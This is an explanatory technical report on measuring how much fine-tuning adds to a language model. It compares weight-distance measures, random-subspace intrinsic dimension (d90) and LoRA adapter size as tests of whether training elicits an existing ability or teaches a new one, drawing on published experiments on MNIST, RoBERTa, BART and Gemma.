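# Intrinsic dimension and adapter size as measures of how much fine-tuning adds

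## What fine-tuning changes, and why distance between weights misleads

Intrinsic dimension and adapter size are two counts of the adjustable numbers a language model needs to learn a task through further training. Engineers care about them because training fewer numbers takes less computing power. When a model can do something only after further training, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or added a new one. One proposal is to treat a small count as evidence that the model already had the ability.

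A language model is a function that takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which developers set by training the model on a very large body of text. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and θ0 stands for its weights. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, on narrower material. It changes the weights to new values θ, and the difference Δθ = θ − θ0 is the update. For a single weight matrix W, the update is ΔW.

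Two kinds of fine-tuning matter most here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies written answers and adjusts the weights so that the model reproduces them token by token. Training minimises the average of −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the supplied answer y after the prompt x. The loss is 4.6 for an answer with probability 1% and 0.7 for one with probability 50%. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates its own answers, an automatic check scores each one (for example, by comparing a number with a key or running code against tests), and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, scores each answer relative to the others in a group generated for the same prompt.

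### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation is fine-tuning that brings out an ability the base model already had, while teaching supplies one it lacked. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) rejects the view that SFT only elicits and reinforcement learning teaches. The answers used in SFT may come from a stronger model or an extensive search, and so may contain behaviour that the base model would not have produced. Reinforcement learning often runs under a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one, and when the penalty is strong, training mostly makes existing behaviour more frequent.

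The algebra shows how much that can amount to. Suppose that training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities differ from those of the base model. The best solution then has the form

q(y|x) ∝ p0(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β),

where p0 is the base model's probability and R the reward. Take a correct answer with reward 1, let every other answer have reward 0, and set β to 0.1. The exponential factor is then about 22,000. If the base model gave the correct answer once in a thousand attempts, the trained model gives it about 96% of the time. On a benchmark that allows one attempt per question this would look like a new ability, although anyone with a thousand samples and a checker could have found the answer in the base model. If the base model gave the correct answer once in a billion attempts, the same training objective lifts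 it only to about one in 45,000. And an answer with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

Zero probability is of little use as a boundary between elicitation and teaching, because the last step of a language model gives some positive probability to almost any string of tokens. Li and Liu therefore draw the line around "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and optimisation. Reweighting behaviours inside that set is elicitation, while enlarging the set is creation, which this report calls teaching. They concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the decoding method and compute budget. This dependence is a real drawback, because the distinction is not definite until someone chooses a budget. An answer that appears once in a thousand samples is within reach for a tester who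 draws ten thousand samples but not for one who draws ten.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what fine-tuning adds, calls the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching it essential for capability evaluation and safety. A developer might test a base model for help with a dangerous task, find none, and later learn that a customer got such help after a short fine-tuning run. If the run elicited a capability the model already had, the test missed something that other people could also bring out, perhaps with a better prompt. If the run taught the model the capability, the test result was correct for the base model, and the danger came from the customer's data.

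### Why the claim needs a limit on training

A model's ability to do a task after fine-tuning is, by itself, weak evidence about the base model, because a large network can be trained to do almost anything. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) works out how large a trainable addition a frozen network needs before it can match a target network. In the simplest setting, where both networks are linear, a large enough addition gives an exact match even if the frozen network did not resemble the target beforehand, subject to a technical condition on the matrices. The result establishes that such weights exist, but not that ordinary training would find them from a given set of examples. In the extreme case, someone could start from random weights and repeat the whole of pretraining as "fine-tuning", and the result would not show that the random network already had the ability.

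Philosophers meet the same difficulty when they define abilities. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, begin from what they take to be the field's working assumption, that a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it does the task reliably. This is too broad, because a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, produces the right sum without any addition. They therefore count only conditions in which the output is best explained by its being directed at the task, which they call trying. A tester can check this by changing 23 to 24, which should change the output, and by rewording the question, which should not. This rules out rigged prompts but not fine-tuning, since a network that has just learned to add really does add and passes both checks. Harding and Sharadin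 handle fine-tuning separately by identifying a model by its architecture and weights, so that the fine-tuned network is a different model and its successes are not successes of the base model. They also hold that fine-tuning and training from scratch differ only in degree. Still, if very little compute, relative to the original training, is enough to produce the ability, that is indirect evidence that the base model already had it.

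That inference is sensible, and Harding and Sharadin rely on something like it. They think training on human preferences leaves most underlying abilities intact, partly because it involves few parameter updates and penalizes large shifts in output. But they leave open how little training is little enough, and compute is an awkward unit for setting that threshold. A run with a badly chosen learning rate may use ten times as much compute as a run with a well-chosen one and produce the same network. A measure of what changed in the network would not depend on how efficient the training was.

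### The length of an update

The most obvious measure of change is distance. Write the weights of the base model and of the fine-tuned model as two long lists of numbers, subtract one from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root:

‖Δθ‖ = √(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + … ).

The norm-based distance between the original and fine-tuned models takes very little computation, needs no test data, and is zero exactly when no weight has changed. Its main defect is that it measures how much the weights changed rather than how much the function they compute changed.

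Distance between weights can mislead because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. For example, the network f(x) = w2 · max(0, w1 · x) has two weights, and its max step leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights (w1, w2) = (1, 1), an input of 3 gives 3. With weights (10, 0.1), the input first becomes 30 and then 3 again. Both settings give the same output for every input.

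| Weights before | Weights after | Function after the change | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1) | 1.1 · max(0, x) | 0.1 |
| (10, 0.1) | (11, 0.1) | 1.1 · max(0, x) | 1.0 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.1, 0.1) | 1.01 · max(0, x) | 0.1 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10, 0.2) | 2 · max(0, x) | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | max(0, x), as before | 9.04 |

The changes in the top two rows both raise w1 by 10%, starting from the same function and ending at the same function, but one change is ten times as long as the other. The next two changes are equally long, but one makes the output 1% larger and the other doubles it. The longest change in the table has no effect on the output.

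Dividing the distance by the length of the original weights does not fix this. A 10% increase in w2 changes the function in the same way whether the weights start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), but its relative length is about 7% in the first case and about 0.1% in the second.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) gives the general argument for networks built from this kind of unit, the rectifier. Because max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z) for any positive α, one can multiply the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next by α without changing the network's behaviour. Each network therefore has infinitely many weight settings that give the same output for every input. The paper applies this argument to a different quantity, flatness, which is how slowly the error rises as one moves the weights away from the solution that training finds. Many researchers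 had taken flatness as a sign that a network would do well on new data. The paper shows that rescaling can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp, by common definitions of sharpness, without changing any of the network's predictions.

The rescaling that changes flatness also changes fine-tuning distance. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the other by α, in both a base model and its fine-tuned version, leaves the outputs of both models unchanged. But if fine-tuning originally moved the two layers by distances a and b, the rescaled layers differ by αa and b/α, and the total distance becomes √(α²a² + b²/α²). A large enough α makes this distance arbitrarily large. Its minimum is √(2ab), and if fine-tuning changed only one of the two layers, a suitable α brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero.

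Even if nobody rescales a base model before fine-tuning it, the distance between weights can mislead. When two different base models are compared, a longer update may reflect only a larger scale. Comparing two runs on the same base model is somewhat more meaningful, because both start from the same θ0 and so use the same coordinates. Ordinary gradient descent is also sensitive to scale, so the scale at which pretraining left the weights does affect where fine-tuning goes. But each layer has its own scale, and the sum of squares adds movements in different layers as if a unit meant the same thing in each. A threshold of the form "any update shorter than this is elicitation" would therefore depend on accidents of initialisation and training settings.

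Modern language models mostly do not consist of plain rectifier layers, but they have their own redundancies, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys. The simplest is permutation, where swapping two hidden units together with their connections gives a distant point in weight space but the same function. Attention, the part of the network that determines how much each token draws on the others, has a much larger redundancy. It multiplies together the results of two weight matrices, one for queries and one for keys. If the query weights are transformed by the inverse of any invertible matrix g and the key weights are adjusted to compensate, g cancels in the product. Choosing g as ten times the identity shrinks the query weights tenfold and enlarges the key weights tenfold, as in the two-weight example. Models that encode word order by rotating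 queries and keys allow fewer choices of g, although uniform scaling still works. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes a similar freedom between the matrices that carry each token's content through an attention head. It also cites work that measures geometry after merging all equivalent weight settings into a single point. This solves the problem in principle, but it requires a complete account of which settings are equivalent and loses the simplicity that made distance attractive.

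Even without any rescaling, updates of similar length can differ greatly in effect, because some weights affect the model's output far more than others. Setting a single weight to zero is an update whose length equals the size of that weight. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights that earlier researchers had identified as critical. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, this raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is undecided.) They also zeroed weights in five other models, chosen only for their large size, and found no measurable effect. This was not a controlled comparison, since the models differed and the update lengths were not matched, but it does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to the effect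 of removing it. The size of the effect also depended on the measure used, as the damaged OLMo-7B's accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### Counting degrees of freedom

The alternative is to count the independent ways the trainer allowed the weights to move, rather than measure how far they moved. This count is the update's degrees of freedom, and researchers measure it in three forms.

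One form is the dimension of a random subspace. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to language models, following a method that Chunyuan Li and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Let D be the number of weights in the model. The trainer picks a much smaller number d, draws a random D × d matrix P, and writes the weights as

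θ = θ0 + Pz.

Here θ0 and P stay fixed, and training adjusts only z, a list of d numbers. Training starts with z at zero, which gives the base model. If d is 1, P is a single random direction, and training can only move the weights along one line through θ0. If d is 2, it can move them within a plane. Every weight in the network may change, but only in combinations set by the random choice of P before training. Storing the result requires the base model, the d numbers and the random seed that generated P.

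The trainer repeats this for many values of d. The smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of full training is the intrinsic dimension, written d90. If full training reaches 85% accuracy, the threshold is 76.5%. For some tasks, models with hundreds of millions of weights have a d90 in the hundreds. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, storing P as an ordinary matrix with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes of memory, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a product of structured matrices that behaves much like a random matrix and can be applied without being stored in full. They also put the small classification layer on top of the model inside the subspace, because otherwise its weights would have been trained freely and not counted in d.

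The second form is rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and a rank-1 matrix is a column vector b times a row vector a. Added to a weight matrix, it responds to one direction in the input, according to how strongly the input lines up with a, and writes one direction, b, into the output. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) builds updates out of such pieces. The trainer freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If the layer takes d_in numbers and returns d_out numbers, B has size d_out × r and A has size r × d_in. The rank of the update BA can then be at most r, and the number of trained parameters is

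r(d_in + d_out).

For a matrix of 4096 by 4096, full training adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1, or about one in 2,000, and 65,536 at rank 8. At rank 2,048, the adapter has as many parameters as the matrix itself. These counts slightly overstate the number of independent parameters, because multiplying B by a number and dividing A by it leaves BA unchanged. The exact number is r(d_in + d_out − r), which is 8,191 at rank 1.

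The trainer also chooses which of the model's many matrices get an adapter. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, used rank 8 on the four attention matrices in each of the 16 layers of OLMo-1B. Each of these 64 matrices is 2048 by 2048 and needs 32,768 adapter parameters, for a total of 2.1 million, or 0.16% of the model. So a low-rank adapter can still have millions of adjustable values, and reporting only the rank leaves out most of what determines that number.

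The third form is the number of trained parameters, however the trainer selects them. The trainer can unfreeze a single layer, only the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its result), or a scattered set of individual weights, and count what is unfrozen. This form covers the other two, since z and the pair B and A are also trained parameters. It is also the least specific, because the same count can allow quite different updates. For example, 8,192 trained values could be a rank-1 adapter on one 4096 by 4096 matrix, all the weights in two rows of that matrix, or the coordinates of a random subspace that can change every weight in the model.

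The trainer sets all three before training but can measure length only afterwards. Fixing a count does not limit how far each value can move, so the single number trained in a run with d = 1 may end at 0.01 or at 10,000. But fixing the count does add a limit to the claim "it can do this after fine-tuning". The claim "it can do this after fine-tuning that adjusts at most 8,192 values" can be false, and for a network with random weights it usually is. A limit on trained parameters, rank or bits is an elicitation budget when any gain achieved within it counts as elicitation.

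## The case for intrinsic dimension

In random-subspace training, the trainer draws the directions before seeing any of the task's examples, so they carry no information about the task. If training in a few hundred such directions nearly matches full training, those few hundred numbers are everything the trainer added, and the rest must come from the base model. This is the strongest argument for treating a small intrinsic dimension as a sign of elicitation. It rests mainly on two papers, one about small image classifiers and game-playing networks and the other about early pretrained language models. Neither paper is about elicitation, so the argument needs a step that isn't in either of them.

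### Intrinsic dimension as a number of constraints

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, begin with a problem that one can solve by hand. A list of 1,000 numbers has to meet ten conditions: the first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Solutions are plentiful, because raising one number and lowering another in the same hundred leaves their sum alone. From any solution there are 990 independent directions in which one can move without breaking a condition. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension as the total number of dimensions D minus the dimension s of the set of solutions:

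d_int = D − s = 1,000 − 990 = 10.

Training in a random subspace gives the same number. With d trained coordinates, the ten conditions become ten linear equations in d unknowns. A solution almost certainly exists with ten unknowns but almost certainly doesn't with nine. Li and colleagues ran the experiment and first found solutions at d = 10.

The same experiment works for a neural network that recognises handwriting, even though nobody can count the conditions it must meet. Li and colleagues searched for d90 as Aghajanyan and colleagues later did, but they started from random weights θ0 instead of a pretrained model. They scaled each column of P to length one, so that a step in z moves the weights about the same distance. They measured accuracy on held-out examples and compared it with that of the best directly trained network. For games, they replaced accuracy with total reward, shifted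 so that the minimum reward counted as zero.

### The measurements of 2018

The first test was MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A fully connected network, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, reached the threshold at about 750 dimensions, or 0.4% of its weights. Storing the trained network took 3.2 kilobytes, plus the random seeds, instead of 793. LeNet, a convolutional network, needed only 290 dimensions. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which suits images because nearby pixels are related.

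| Problem | Network | Weights | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, shuffled labels | Fully connected, larger | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
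| Inverted pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Walking humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| Atari Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |

CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, took about ten times as many dimensions as MNIST for both kinds of network. The control tasks varied more widely. Balancing a simulated pendulum took four dimensions, while making a simulated humanoid walk took about as many as classifying MNIST digits. Li and colleagues also tested the two requirements of a related balancing game separately. The d90 was 25 for the full game, 23 for only keeping the pole upright, and 7 for only keeping the cart within bounds, so the pole accounts for most of the difficulty.

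Intrinsic dimension depended much more on the task than on the size of the network. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, while d90, measured against the same standard for every network, varied by a factor of 1.33. For the networks they tried, Li and colleagues concluded that once a network is large enough for the problem, each extra weight adds one dimension to the set of solutions without changing the number of constraints.

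These networks were small even by 2018 standards, and the counts were not always low. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, a network with 1.25 million weights reached 34.3% accuracy in a subspace of 500,000 dimensions, compared with 55.5% when trained directly. The result showed only that d90 was above 500,000, or 40% of the number of weights.

### Two controls

Shuffling the labels tests whether a low intrinsic dimension reflects a pattern in the data. Li and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images a random digit as its label, so the network could only memorise which label went with which image. Since no network can predict random labels for new images, they measured d90 on the training images. The network needed 190,000 dimensions, or 3.8 per label, compared with about 750 for the true labels. With only a tenth of the images, it needed 90,000, or 18 per label.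 Ten times as many images therefore required only about twice as many dimensions. Li and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network builds some machinery for memorising that all the images share.

The other control kept the labels and applied the same random reordering of pixels to every image. A fully connected network has no preferred order of inputs, so the reordered task is exactly as hard for it as the original, and d90 stayed at 750. For LeNet, whose filters combine neighbouring pixels, d90 rose from 290 to 1,400. (A summary table in the paper's supplement gives 275 and 650, so the size of the increase is uncertain.) The reordering preserved the information in the images but made it a worse fit for LeNet's design, so intrinsic dimension depends on both the task and the network.

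This dependence on the network makes the measure interesting for elicitation, since a base model's weights might suit a task the way LeNet's design suits pictures. But the absolute counts from 2018 are not evidence of elicitation, because the networks started from random weights and learned to read digits only through training the 750 numbers. Showing that a small count reflects something a model had already learned requires comparing counts for the same task with more and less pretraining.

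### Making random subspaces affordable for language models

Aghajanyan and colleagues asked why ordinary training can adjust hundreds of millions of weights using only hundreds or thousands of examples without failing badly. They proposed that this is possible because fine-tuning a pretrained model is a problem with few dimensions. In their tests, they replaced P with structured matrices known as the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for their larger networks.

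Fastfood replaces one large random matrix with a chain of simple operations on the d trained numbers:

M = H G Π H B.

The matrices apply from right to left. B flips the sign of each number at random. H, a Hadamard matrix, has only +1 and −1 as entries, so each of its outputs is a sum of all the inputs with a different pattern of signs. Π shuffles the results, G multiplies each by a random number drawn from a bell curve, and H mixes them again. The chain returns d numbers, and repeating it with fresh random draws produces enough for every weight in the network. A fast algorithm for multiplying by H takes about d · log₂ d additions and subtractions, or 10,240 for d = 1,024, while an ordinary matrix would need about a million multiplications. For a network of 60 million weights, with d at 1% of that number, Li and colleagues measured 0.8 seconds per training pass through the projection and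 estimated over an hour for an ordinary random matrix.

Fully random projections are guaranteed to approximately preserve lengths, but Schioppa (2024) proved in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* that Fastfood lacks this guarantee for some inputs. In practice the difference may be small. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) compared Fastfood with an ordinary random matrix on one network that predicts a property of materials, and performance recovered in much the same way with both.

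Aghajanyan and colleagues used two versions of the method. The direct version treats all the weights as one long list. The structure-aware version also trains a scale λ for each layer:

θᵢ = θ0,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ,

where i is the layer. In a model with m layers, m of the d trained numbers are scales and the remaining d − m are coordinates in z, so the total is still d. The scales allow training to concentrate the update in the layers that matter for the task, which a purely random projection cannot do.

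### Counts for pretrained models

In the two main tasks, the model judges whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training pairs of sentences, and QQP has about 363,000 pairs of questions. Aghajanyan and colleagues used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, each in a smaller and a larger size. For each model and task, they trained in 100 subspaces with between 10 and 10,000 dimensions, trying four learning rates in each.

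| Model | MRPC, direct | MRPC, structure-aware | QQP, direct | QQP, structure-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The paper's best-known result is the figure of 207 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 828 bytes, roughly the length of a paragraph of text. That seems too little to hold the vocabulary and grammar needed to recognise a paraphrase, and RoBERTa had already been pretrained on English text. The natural conclusion is that θ0 already contained this knowledge and that fine-tuning used the 207 numbers to apply it to a yes-or-no question.

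Comparing d90 across stages of pretraining supports this more directly than any single count does. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 10,000 steps. They then searched for each copy's d90, between 100 and 4 million dimensions, on six tasks that included judging whether a review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. On all six, d90 fell steadily during pretraining, although pretraining never used the tasks' examples. Easier tasks had a lower d90 throughout. For example, judging Yelp reviews took fewer dimensions than ANLI, a set of inference questions known to be difficult.

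The fall in d90 is more impressive because each copy had to reach 90% of its own score after full fine-tuning. Later copies generally scored higher, so they met a higher standard with fewer trained numbers. The curves for some tasks start late, however, because the earliest copies have no d90. Either those copies could not beat a constant guess even after full fine-tuning, or training in the subspace was unstable.

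The problem of the ten sums helps to explain why a better starting point should lower the count. Let the error be the sum of the squared misses. If all 1,000 numbers start at zero, the error is 1² + 2² + … + 10² = 385. Training in d random directions leaves, on average, a fraction 1 − d/10 of the starting error. Reducing the error from 385 to 10 therefore takes all ten directions, since nine would leave 38.5. If the starting error is 20, five directions are enough on average. Removing the error completely takes ten directions from either starting point, even if the second already satisfies seven of the ten conditions, because a random direction that repairs one sum disturbs the others. In this example, a better starting point lowers the count only because the experimenter accepts an approximate solution.

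Model size appeared to have a similar effect to pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d90 on MRPC for existing models from eight families and found that it tended to fall as the number of weights rose. Size had made almost no difference in the networks that Li and colleagues trained from random weights. This contrast fits the idea that a larger model learns more from pretraining and so has less left to learn, but the evidence is weaker than for the stages of pretraining. The models differed in their training data and methods as well as in size, and the researchers were unable to run the cleaner experiment of training one kind of model at many sizes. Among models of around 100 million weights, the method of pretraining mattered a good deal, and RoBERTa's did best. The trend also had exceptions, such as BERT-Large, which needed more dimensions than BERT-Base on MRPC in the direct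 version.

### A bound on the error for new examples

Lower counts also went with better results on new examples. Among the saved copies of RoBERTa-Base, those with a lower d90 had higher accuracy on held-out data and a smaller gap between training and held-out accuracy. Aghajanyan and colleagues back this with a theorem. For a model trained in a subspace of d dimensions on m examples, with high probability,

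error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + O(√(d/m)).

The number of weights in the full model does not appear in the theorem's bound. The proof adapts earlier work on compressing networks and relies on counting models. If each of the d trained numbers is stored at one of r possible levels, a subspace fixed before training contains at most r^d different models. The fewer models training can choose from, the less likely it is that one of them fits the m training examples by luck. The margin for such luck grows with √(d · log r / m). The number format fixes r, so the theorem's constant includes the factor that depends on it.

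The constant makes a large difference for MRPC. With 32-bit numbers and the usual constants for a counting argument, d = 207 and m = 3,700 give a margin of about 0.79, which guarantees almost nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The 207 numbers contain 6,624 bits, more than enough in principle to record 3,700 yes-or-no answers. For QQP, with d = 774 and m = 363,000, the margin is about 0.15, and 24,768 bits could not record all the answers. The bound is therefore useful for QQP, even though MRPC has the smaller d. If the calculation had used all of RoBERTa-Large's roughly 355 million weights, the margin for MRPC would have been about 1,000.

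Aghajanyan and colleagues note that the theorem covers only models trained inside the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, and they say no one had yet proved that it stays within a similarly small space, though they think experiments suggest it does.

They measured low values of d90 and saw them fall during pretraining. From this they infer that pretraining implicitly minimises the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and that this helps explain why fine-tuning works with so few examples. They also interpret the trained numbers as a compressed description of the task for someone who already has the base model, and pretraining as learning how to compress. The experiments do not test this interpretation separately.

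The conclusion that fine-tuning elicits an existing ability is stronger still. Even if the base model contains nearly everything the task requires, it may have only the underlying knowledge (what words mean, which phrases can replace one another) and not the ability to judge paraphrases. The 207 numbers might elicit an existing ability or build a new one from that knowledge. The experiments support the claim that the task needs little that the model lacks, which is weaker than the claim that the model could already do the task.

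### What d90 leaves to the search and the optimiser

An experimenter finds d90 by trying subspaces, so it is an upper limit on the number of dimensions a task requires. A smaller subspace that wasn't tried might also contain a good solution. Aghajanyan and colleagues call their estimate crude for this reason and think the true figure is probably much lower. The choice of subspace can change the estimate considerably. Their structure-aware version, which adds a scale for each layer, cut the count for BERT-Large on MRPC from 2,493 to 1,037. Other researchers choose better subspaces by using the paths of earlier training runs.

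The shuffled labels give an idea of how loose the limit can be. Each label is a random digit, which carries 3.3 bits of information. Li and colleagues' network used 3.8 numbers per label, or about 122 bits in 32-bit format, and still got some labels wrong.

A run can also fail because the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the trained numbers step by step, fails to find a solution that the subspace contains. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) derive the subspace dimension at which training succeeds from the geometry of the low-loss region, but they found that it still varied with the training protocol. The optimiser also affects the accuracy a run must reach to count as a success. In Li and colleagues' MNIST experiments, d90 was generally higher with Adam, a common optimiser, than with plain gradient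 descent, because direct training with Adam reached a higher accuracy and so raised the threshold.

Because of these uncertainties, d90 is more informative when it is small. If d90 is 207, then 207 numbers were enough to reach that score, however the experimenter found them. A d90 of 500,000 is poor evidence that fine-tuning taught the model a lot, because the count could also be high if random directions suited the task badly or the optimiser got stuck.

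### The 90% threshold

Li and colleagues first tried to measure the smallest dimension at which training in a subspace performs as well as training all the weights directly. The results varied widely. Matching a finely tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as the network had weights, but sometimes restricting training to a subspace improved accuracy slightly, and the measured dimension dropped sharply. They instead set the threshold at 90% of the directly trained network's performance. They chose that figure after looking at plots of accuracy against dimension, as a compromise between good solutions and stable measurements, and expected a somewhat different threshold to leave most of their conclusions intact.

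Measuring intrinsic dimension requires some fixed tolerance. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines it strictly, as the smallest d at which a random plane is certain to meet the set of solutions. Under this definition, any set of solutions of limited extent has an intrinsic dimension equal to the full number of weights. But the choice of tolerance can change the count by more than a factor of ten. A ResNet, a more accurate kind of convolutional network, needed between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of LeNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It needed between 20,000 and 50,000 to reach 90% of its own, much higher accuracy. A better network can therefore have a higher d90 simply because its target accuracy is higher.

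The 90% threshold is also a problem for measuring elicitation, because it applies to the final score rather than to the improvement from fine-tuning. Suppose that two thirds of the pairs in a paraphrase test have the answer "yes", and that full fine-tuning reaches 90%. The threshold is then 81%. A model that always answers "yes" scores 67%, so the restricted run has to recover only 14 of the 23 points that full fine-tuning added, or about 61% of the gap. If full fine-tuning reached only 70%, the threshold would be 63%, and a model that always answers "yes" would pass without having learned anything about paraphrases. Li and colleagues' adjustment for games, which sets the minimum reward to zero, partly avoids this. For language models, it would be better to set the threshold as a percentage of the gap between the base model's score and the score after full fine-tuning.

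### Tests on longer answers and larger models

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension on tasks where the model chooses from a short list of answers. Schioppa tested whether it is also low for text generation. He built random projections that use less memory than Fastfood and searched for the intrinsic dimension in a single training run, doubling the number of dimensions whenever progress stalled. Repeated searches agreed within a factor of two, and separate runs at half the estimated dimension stayed below the performance threshold, as expected.

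Schioppa found a d90 of 8,192 for RoBERTa on SNLI, a task with three possible answers about how two sentences relate. This was in line with the earlier work. He then fine-tuned BART, a model with about 134 million weights, to summarize news articles. The d90 was between 17 and 34 million, depending on the projection, when he measured performance with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. It rose to the size of the whole model with ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Schioppa sees the BART results as a challenge to the belief that fine-tuning language models generally has a low intrinsic dimension.

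One summarisation task cannot show that writing always takes many dimensions, and Schioppa leaves a fuller study to later work. But the result does show that the finding that a few hundred numbers are enough depended on the kind of task. Choosing between "yes" and "no" requires much less from an update than matching the wording of reference summaries. Some of the millions of dimensions may go into the style of those references, which a model could summarise well without. The two ROUGE scores are for the same model on the same task, yet the resulting dimension counts differ by a factor of at least four, so d90 partly measures how strict the scoring is.

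Work on models with billions of weights has moved from random subspaces to other kinds. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *PMSS*, fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion weights inside fixed subspaces built from selected rows and columns of the models' own weight matrices. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, still looked for a minimum count, but they counted trained LoRA parameters instead of using random projections of all the weights, which they consider hard to train in and suboptimal for larger models. Their figures are therefore not comparable with a d90 from a random subspace.

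Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on school arithmetic problems. They kept the problems the same but varied the form of the written solutions. They also used a new threshold, which required every version to reach 90% of the best training accuracy that any version achieved after one pass through the data. Solutions written as short programs and run by a computer needed 1.49 million parameters. Ordinary step-by-step explanations from a larger Gemma model needed 2.05 million. Answers without any working needed 5.2 billion, which is more than the model has, because an adapter at full rank contains two full-sized matrices for each one it modifies.

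With full capacity, the version trained on bare answers solved 15% of new problems, while the version that wrote programs solved 63%. The first version had probably memorised many of its training answers, much as Li and colleagues' network memorised random labels. A tester who had only bare answers to train on would have concluded that Gemma needed billions of new numbers to do school arithmetic, but less than a thousandth as many were enough when the training examples showed the working.

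## The case for adapter size as a limit on elicitation

Prasad and colleagues fixed a level of performance and looked for the smallest adapter that reached it. A tester can instead fix the adapter's size first, as an elicitation budget, and count any gain within it as elicited. A small adapter, like a small random subspace, can hold only a little information, so the rest of the information behind the gain must come from the frozen weights.

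Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA (low-rank adaptation) in 2021 to reduce the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning. LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the change in the weights during adaptation has a low "intrinsic rank", as *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises it. If that is right, a product of two thin matrices can replace the full update with little loss in performance. Even then, the update's low rank would not show whether the model already had the ability before fine-tuning. A test for elicitation also needs a limit on adapter size that teaching a new ability would exceed.

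### Recovering the gap with randomly chosen parameters

In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) treat elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information, which they set through the number of trained parameters. They choose these parameters at random and measure the gap recovered, the share of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model that the restricted run achieves.

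Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Like d90, these parameter counts are upper bounds on the number needed. Donoway and colleagues found the same pattern across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. It also held when the models had more computing power for answering.

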